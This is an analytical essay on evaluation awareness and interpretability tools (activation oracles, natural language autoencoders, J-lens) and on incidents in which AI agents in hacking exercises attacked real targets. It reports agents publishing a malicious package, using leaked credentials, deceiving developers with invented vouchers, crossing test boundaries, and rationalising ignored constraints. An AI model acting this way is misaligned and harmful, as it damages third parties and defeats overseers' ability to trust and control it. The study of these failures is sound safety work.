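Researchers can ask an activation oracle any question about a model's activations, whereas a probe tests only for one thing chosen in advance. The oracle is a copy of the model, lightly retrained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. Researchers can ask it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compare how strongly it favours each answer. Because the order of the options affects the result, Donnelly and colleagues asked in both orders. They also asked with the retraining switched off, to see how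 much it had contributed.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, generate a paragraph about an activation without needing a question. An autoencoder learns to compress its input into a form from which it can rebuild the original, and in an NLA that form is prose. A paragraph could be useful for rebuilding an activation and still contain a false statement about what the model believed. Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate.

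The company's template lens, or T-lens, produces only a score for a single word, based on how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before that word in a large collection of texts. A high score for "probably" may mean that the model is uncertain, or that it is writing the kind of sentence in which people often use the word.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into words it makes the model more likely to produce. To do this, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged the activation's effect on the model's later output over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens finds the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*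 that these concepts occupy a band of middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens the concepts to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

This helps with beliefs that a model holds but does not state. Suppose an agent writes about a simulation while carrying out an attack. If "real company" appears among these concepts at the time, the agent could have written about a real company but wrote something else. If signs of a real company affect the attack without appearing among these concepts, the agent may be unable to report them, and it would sincerely deny noticing them if an interviewer asked.

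But a model can have a concept ready to put into words without holding a belief about it. A model about to write "this is not a real company" also has "real" and "company" ready. A list of words doesn't show how the concepts fit together, which researchers would need to know to tell a denial from a doubt.

### A model whose answer is partly known

Researchers can't check any of these readings without knowing what the model believed, and they usually don't know. Asking the model changes the text it is working from. Labelling each prompt by its source doesn't help either, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

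Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this by training a model to leave a sign of its belief. They generated about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of AI models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents, and then trained it to keep using the symbol but stop writing about evaluations in its reasoning. They told it in a system prompt that it belonged to the fictional family.

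The model put the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to a set of exam questions, but in only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model it was being evaluated, the share for harmful requests rose to 94.3%. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers on every set they tried, including the exam questions.

They then used the activations from before the symbol appeared to predict whether it would:

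| Method | Versions tried | Median score of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 0.66 |
| J-lens | 22 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.63 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Each score in the table comes from the best of many versions, so some of the lead over guessing may be luck. The oracle had only a small lead over a copy of the model without the retraining, which reached 0.58 when the researchers picked its best score from the same set of versions. Four probes built from contrasting prompts, one following a recipe in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, had median scores between 0.45 and 0.56.

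Another of those four used Hua and colleagues' direction. As a probe, it did no better than guessing in most of the tests. But steering with it raised the share of harmful requests answered with the symbol from 5% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered the share to 0.2%. Successful steering therefore does not show that a probe using the same direction correctly detects what the model recognises when it isn't being steered.

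The methods may be better than they look, because the symbol is an imperfect record of belief. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that it seemed to be answering a test question, but not where that model had suspected that somebody was evaluating its behaviour, which is closer to what matters in a safety test. The symbol was also almost absent when the model worked as an agent. In one set of agent tasks, it appeared in only 0.4% of runs, even though the prompt included a statement that the model was being evaluated. The model had probably not learned to use the symbol in that setting, so we can't take its absence as a sign of disbelief.

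The study therefore shows how poorly these methods can do on short prompts with obvious cues. An agent a thousand actions into a break-in is a harder case, because researchers don't have even an imperfect symbol to check the methods' results against.

### What Anthropic found inside Mythos 5

Anthropic applied the T-lens and NLAs to the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The sentences that described the environment as simulated contained no hedges such as "probably" or "perhaps", but the T-lens detected signs of such words at 11.6% of token positions in those sentences, versus 8.2% in similar text chosen for comparison.

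This could be unspoken doubt, or it could come from the topic, since people who write about whether something is simulated often write "probably". Even a doubt is much weaker than a belief that the target is real. In one interview, Mythos 5 put the chance that the target was real at 5%, which would be enough to make "probably simulated" an accurate description of its view.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them, or 19%, the NLA's description contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only cases in which the surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation, so the NLA could not simply have copied the idea from that text. In one passage, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout run by the payment company Stripe and entered a standard test card number. The NLA described a real Stripe checkout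 page that had just loaded. In another, the model assumed that the simulation had a source of cryptocurrency for players, and the NLA described the wallet as real, funded and open to anyone.

The word "real" is ambiguous here. A programmer might call a checkout page real because it loaded instead of showing an error, and a wallet real because it has money in it. An agent needs to keep track of both facts, even in a simulation. Another description called the network real, which is harder to explain this way.

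We would also want to know how often NLAs wrongly produce the same signal. The exercise's simulated machines could again serve as a control. If the NLA's output also described those machines as real 19% of the time, the 44 cases would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Anthropic does not report this comparison.

The signals came from the activations behind the passages in which Mythos 5 called the environment simulated. If they do reflect doubt, the model had that doubt as it wrote those passages, and did not merely think of it when an interviewer asked. But Anthropic gives only one total for the whole run, so we can't tell whether the signal was present before actions 60 to 69, when the model chose its plan, or whether it faded later. In interviews, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on real systems far less often by action 250 than just after it chose its plan. If the internal signal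 also fell over that period, the model had probably come to believe its own account, but if it stayed level, the model was more likely leaving out something it still registered.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 interview answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted the answer if at least three runs showed signs of rationalisation on at least ten tokens. 103 answers (4%) met this standard. In one case, the NLA described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued.

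The internal research model provides a partial control. It had often said that it would not attack a real target but then carried on, and 10 of those 210 answers showed the signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. But it doesn't say how many answers of that kind it checked. If there were only 15, and the true rate was the same 4.8%, it would have found none about half the time:

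(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

In that model's own run, the NLAs consistently detected rationalisation at only one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but was still looking for reasons to continue. Anthropic found no other sign in the run that the model was holding back doubts or a belief that its environment was real. This fits the transcript, in which the model argued at length about whether the environment was real. It also suggests that the tools don't find a hidden belief in every run.

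Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results "inconclusive on their own" but says they weakly suggest a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. It gives them some weight because they agree with the interviews. Such a gap would be less unusual than it sounds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared its probe scores with what six models wrote on each prompt and found almost no relation. For most of the models, the probe scores matched the writing no better than scores from a random direction did. A mismatch can mean that a model is leaving something out or that the tool is measuring something else. The earlier sign Anthropic reported, that Mythos 5 was internally aware that some reckless actions were transgressive, concerns whether the actions were permitted, not whether the targets were real.

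### What strong evidence would look like

To show convincingly that an agent acted on a belief that it was in a simulation, researchers would first need a probe that detects whether the agent believes the target is real. They should test the probe on agent runs that were not used to train it. The probe should give the same reading when the agent sees a genuine certificate, a company register or a customer's reply, since a belief that the target is real would draw on all of them. It should also detect the belief before the agent acts, because a later reading may reflect the agent's explanation of what it has done.

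The researchers would then steer the agent towards "real" and see whether it stopped, and steer another copy towards "simulated" to see whether it attacked more often. They would leave the transcript and the rules about scope unchanged. Different combinations of results would support different accounts:

| Probe just before the attack | Steering towards "real" | Most likely account |
|---|---|---|
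| "Simulated" | Attacks fall, and harmless work continues | The agent acted on a simulation belief |
| "Simulated" | The agent writes "real" but attacks as often | It held the belief but would have attacked anyway |
| "Real" | Little changes | It recognised a real target and attacked regardless |
| Either | Attacks fall, but a random direction does the same | The steering damaged the agent, so the result shows nothing about belief |

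The second and third accounts need a check that the steering was strong enough to work. The researchers could show the same agent a certificate and ask whether it was genuine. If steering changed that answer but not the attacks, they could be more confident that the belief had made no difference.

The point where the internal research model recognised a real company is a good place to try the probe. The model stopped in 5.5% of Anthropic's re-runs from there, so about 55 in 1,000 re-runs should stop. If a probe could identify most of those 55 before the model had written anything about the company being real, it would be detecting something connected with the decision to stop, whereas a probe that could identify them only afterwards might just be responding to the text.

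Anthropic's assessment describes readings of Mythos 5's internal activity but no steering experiment. The NLA signals at 44 actions fit an agent that recognised real targets and attacked them anyway. They also fit an agent that sincerely believed it was in a simulation, because so little is known about how often such signals are wrong.

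## Intent, recklessness and biased reasoning

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it meant to attack an imitation of a package registry and hit the real one by mistake. If it didn't believe this, it knew it might be harming strangers and carried on. In both cases it was trying to get the flag, so neither means it wanted to harm anybody.

Whether the harm was a mistake therefore depends on whether the model sincerely believed it was being tested, but a sincere mistake can still be inexcusable. Anthropic's view of how excusable the harm was changed a great deal in six weeks.

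### From operational failure to recklessness

On 30 July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, and an alignment failure is a fault in what the model itself is disposed to do. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so the company thought the models had concluded "arguably reasonably" that everything they encountered was simulated. But it said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. It was reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

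On 31 August, Anthropic identified two alignment issues in addition to the operational failure: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It still held that the test set-up had contributed. It listed questions it could not yet answer, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their environments were real.

In its September assessment, Anthropic settled on "biased reasoning", which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favour justifying one's actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. The company already knew in July what the three models had done. Its new evidence came mostly from experiments, and the readings of internal activity added little. Copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the same outputs as real when they saw them in isolation,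 and stronger evidence that a target was real changed the model's statements much more than its actions. The re-runs of the internal research model weakened the July account most, because they showed that the stop Anthropic had found encouraging was rare.

In mitigation, Anthropic says that the agents pursued only their assigned exercises, that some tried to stop, that each worked alone, and that none hid what it had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack a computer and additional safeguards are running. It also says that neither fault is new. In a business exercise during an earlier test, Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing after calling it unethical.

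The lack of concealment is slight evidence that the stated belief was sincere, since an agent that thinks nobody is real has no reason to hide its actions. But Mythos 5 isn't always so open. In AISI's test, it denied that its code was malicious and invented people to vouch for it. Infobae reports that Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its internal evaluations, but maintained that the model had no goals of its own.

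Few users run hacking exercises, but many will at some point give an agent a task that it can't complete within its limits. Anthropic simulated this situation with programming and data-engineering tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never tried.

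### The excuse, premise by premise

Written out in full, the excuse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent believed that nobody could be harmed.
2. The belief was reasonable.
3. The action would have been acceptable if the belief had been true.
4. So the action shows no bad disposition.

Opus 4.7 does not meet the first premise. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, 89% of its answers were yes. It gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, in addition to the 25% it gave to a real company that was not involved. By its own estimate, it was probably handling real people's data, so its excuse has to be that the company had consented. But a company that lets players attack its application has not necessarily agreed to let them delete a user's account, and the users whose chat histories the model read had not agreed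 to anything.

The first two premises fit the internal research model better. For most of the run it wrote that its targets were simulated, and it had put some effort into checking whether they were. The third premise does not fit, because the model had no obvious right to break into what it believed were other competitors' targets.

The third premise is the strongest for Mythos 5, because publishing the package could have been the intended solution in a sealed exercise. The first premise is uncertain, because in interviews early in the run the model often acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems.

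Mythos 5 has the most trouble with the second premise, although the prompt partly supports it. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything, so an agent that finds itself online learns only that the statement is false or that the internet is fake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody misconfigures the network.

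A false statement in the prompt can explain why Mythos 5 began by assuming it was in a simulation. It is a much weaker defence for still assuming so several hundred actions later, after the model had encountered real bot protection and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent as well as biased, because the model never tested the environment systematically, even though its plan required steps that would make little sense in a simulation.

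The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag scenario that could not be solved within the permitted scope and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 said that something was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

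The models were right that nobody could be hurt. If that were a complete excuse, it would cover every run, but it would not explain why Mythos 5 caused simulated harm about seven times as often as Sonnet 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the scenario was fake, and were also less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude this. That second difference must come from something other than the stated belief. The exact rates are less reliable, because another model plays the environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

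### The shipowner who talked himself round

"The Ethics of Belief" (1877), by the mathematician and philosopher William Clifford, gives an example of sincere but self-serving belief. A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be safe. He tells himself that it has come home from many voyages, puts his trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance.

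Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths even though his belief was sincere, because he had no right to hold it on the evidence he had. In Mythos 5's favour, it got its belief from the people in charge instead of talking itself into it. But Clifford objects to how the shipowner treated his doubts, and Mythos 5 had a well-founded doubt at action 81 that it dismissed one action later without checking anything.

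Clifford adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he would have been right only by luck. The same applies to a model that uses bad reasoning to conclude that a test is simulated when it really is. The conclusion is true and nobody is hurt, but the same reasoning would have led the model to attack a real target.

Clifford also considers the reply that only the shipowner's action was wrong, and grants that a man who is certain his ship is sound still has a duty to have it examined. This may be the essay's most useful point for AI agents, because we can say that Mythos 5 should have checked before releasing malicious code without knowing what it believed. The internal research model did check, so it is more like a shipowner who has his ship inspected but reads the report too favourably.

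### Mistake, recklessness and wilful blindness

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many American states have drawn on, allows a mistake of fact as a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A hunter who kills a man he honestly mistook for a deer has not knowingly killed a person. The defence fails if the defendant would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as he believed. This rule would apply to the internal research model, since by its own account it was breaking into other competitors' targets.

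Under the same code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He doesn't have to think that the harm is likely. In one interview, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Suppose that it had gone ahead with this estimate in mind. Counting only the expected harm, the attack would have been worth the risk if:

0.05 × harm to a real target < value of the flag

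The harm would have to be less than 20 times the value of the flag. At the 1–2% the model gave when challenged, the limit would be between 50 and 100 times. A flag from a practice exercise is worth almost nothing outside the exercise, while a break-in can cost a company a great deal, so an agent can be almost sure that it is in a simulation and still be reckless.

But this estimate came from an interview, and a court would want to know whether the defendant had the risk in mind at the time. Anthropic uses "recklessness" more broadly, for agents that keep going when harm is possible, whether or not they notice the risk. The early version of Opus 4.6 hardly ever considered who owned its targets. A lawyer would probably call that negligence, which means missing a risk that one should have noticed.

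Wilful blindness is harder to establish. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Mythos 5 failed to investigate, but nothing in the published evidence shows that it took steps to avoid finding out. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists still doesn't know it if he actually believes the opposite. Someone who has fully deceived himself can therefore lack knowledge in the legal sense, though Clifford would still blame him.

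The legal analogy fails in several places. A court assumes there is a fact about what a person was aware of at a particular moment. This is harder to assume for Mythos 5, which acknowledged harm twice as often when the interviewer called the question private. Anthropic also says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Courts judge whether a mistake was reasonable by imagining what a reasonable person would have done. With AI models, investigators can give the same transcript to other models and observe what they do. But no single model can serve as the standard. For example, Opus 5 refused to continue with Mythos 5's plan but almost always went ahead when given the internal research model's transcript.

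A person acquitted because of a reasonable mistake may never be in that position again, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model that makes the same mistake each time. It therefore has to change the model or its surroundings even if nobody is to blame. The developer also trained the model and wrote the misleading prompt. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks.

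### Which outcome would have made it stop?

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a formal definition of intention in "The Reasons that Agents Act" (2024). An agent intends an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about, so it should lose its reason to act if the outcome is going to happen anyway. In simplified form, an agent that does A intends outcome X if some alternative B satisfies:

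expected value of B, with X guaranteed as it would occur under A ≥ expected value of A

The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, which excludes irrelevant ones. Suppose the flag is worth 1 to Mythos 5, publishing the package would deliver it half the time, and the effort subtracts 0.1. Publishing is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Mythos 5 would get the flag anyway in the cases where publishing would have delivered it, doing nothing would be worth 0.5, more than publishing. It would then have no reason to publish, so under this definition it intends to get the flag.

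An agent that cares only about the flag and the effort would give these results:

| Outcome already guaranteed | Reason left to publish the package | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the flag | None | Yes, as its goal |
| The target company's machine gives up its credentials | None | Yes, as a means |
| Security companies' scanners install the package | It still needs the flag | No |
| A real company suffers harm | It still needs the flag | No |

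Harm to a real company is a side effect of the agent's actions whether or not it sincerely believes it is in a simulation. The difference is whether it foresees the harm. We would therefore learn little about whether Mythos 5 is safe from a finding that it had no harmful intent.

Later in the run, Mythos 5 used a scanner's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. It intended to enter the database, since it would have had no reason to log in if it already had what the database might contain. It may not have intended to enter a *real* database, but the test applies only to an action's outcomes, and whether the database was real is a circumstance of the action.

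Some of the incidents come close to this test. OpenAI's agents could already calculate their flags but did not just submit them, so they wanted to pass the scorer's check as well. The internal research model was ready to quit once it could do so without penalty, which suggests that it may have been trying partly to avoid a penalised failure. But the new instructions also described quitting as acceptable, and that alone could have made it ready to quit. A cleaner experiment would be to give the model its flag just before it attacked the neighbouring machines and see whether it still attacked them.

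### Habit or motive

Reasoning can be biased without being motivated. A model that has spent most of its training in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, whatever action it is considering. Anthropic raises this possibility. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it found that the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly each time, that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, the model noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then paid anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

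Other training episodes are more consistent with a motive. Anthropic searched for cases in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued that it could ignore it, and sorted the Mythos 5 cases by type of argument. The most common argument, at 42.1%, was that the tests would not check for compliance. Only 0.5% were "This isn't real". A habit of assuming it is in a simulation can't explain the model's other arguments, which don't depend on being in one. In 18.6% of cases the model invented an excuse to give up, so the motive, if there is one, may be to end the task in any way it can. However, these episodes were much milder than the PyPI incident, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they are related to it.

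According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent in AISI's incident wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." It still appears to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test. In the PyPI run, another copy of the model had treated the year 2026 as proof of a simulation. If the model simply had a habit of calling things simulated, it should have called GitHub simulated too. Here the agent doubted only the people, whose reality was the main objection to its plan. A test could place actors on a real website, but the agent needed evidence that this one did.

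An experimenter could separate habit from motive by reversing what the agent has to gain. The task might be to repair a fault on a live server while leaving all test copies alone, with the same mixture of genuine certificates and odd response times. An agent that says "simulated" out of habit would still tend to say it, while an agent with a motive would now tend to say "real", because that answer would let it make the repair.

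### Was the July account too lenient?

Critics of the July account could draw much of their evidence from the account itself. It reported that Mythos 5 explained away evidence that the internet it was using was real, and that the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one, yet it still attributed most of what happened to a false belief. Critics also objected that Anthropic had taken the models' written reasoning at face value, which its own research warns against. They doubted that the newest model's decision to stop showed progress, since the three models had faced different exercises. Anthropic itself had cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

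Defenders replied that the models had not set out to hack anybody real. The operators had told them to attack, said they were offline, and then connected them to the internet. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a related point about AISI's incident, telling Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind such an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, saw a fault in the agents too, because they repeatedly took useful routes that nobody had authorised, across several companies with strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

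The defenders are right about the network, and Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. But a fault in the set-up doesn't rule out a fault in the model, and the July account was wrong to weigh one against the other. Other models stopped when given the same false prompt and history as Mythos 5. The prompt also does little to excuse Opus 4.7, which had noticed on its own that the website was real.

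The disagreement affects what developers should do next. If the agents were honestly confused, better information should help. One proposal is to require agents, before attacking anything, to consult a public server that confirms they are on the real internet. The experimental results are mixed. A plain statement that the host was live kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, but a similar statement about the target did not reduce its attacks in AISI's tests, as Punto Informatico reports.

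If the agents were reasoning towards a conclusion that let them continue, developers have to change how the models are trained. Anthropic had prepared training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees preferred the version trained without them. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training on a broader set of such tasks. That copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.
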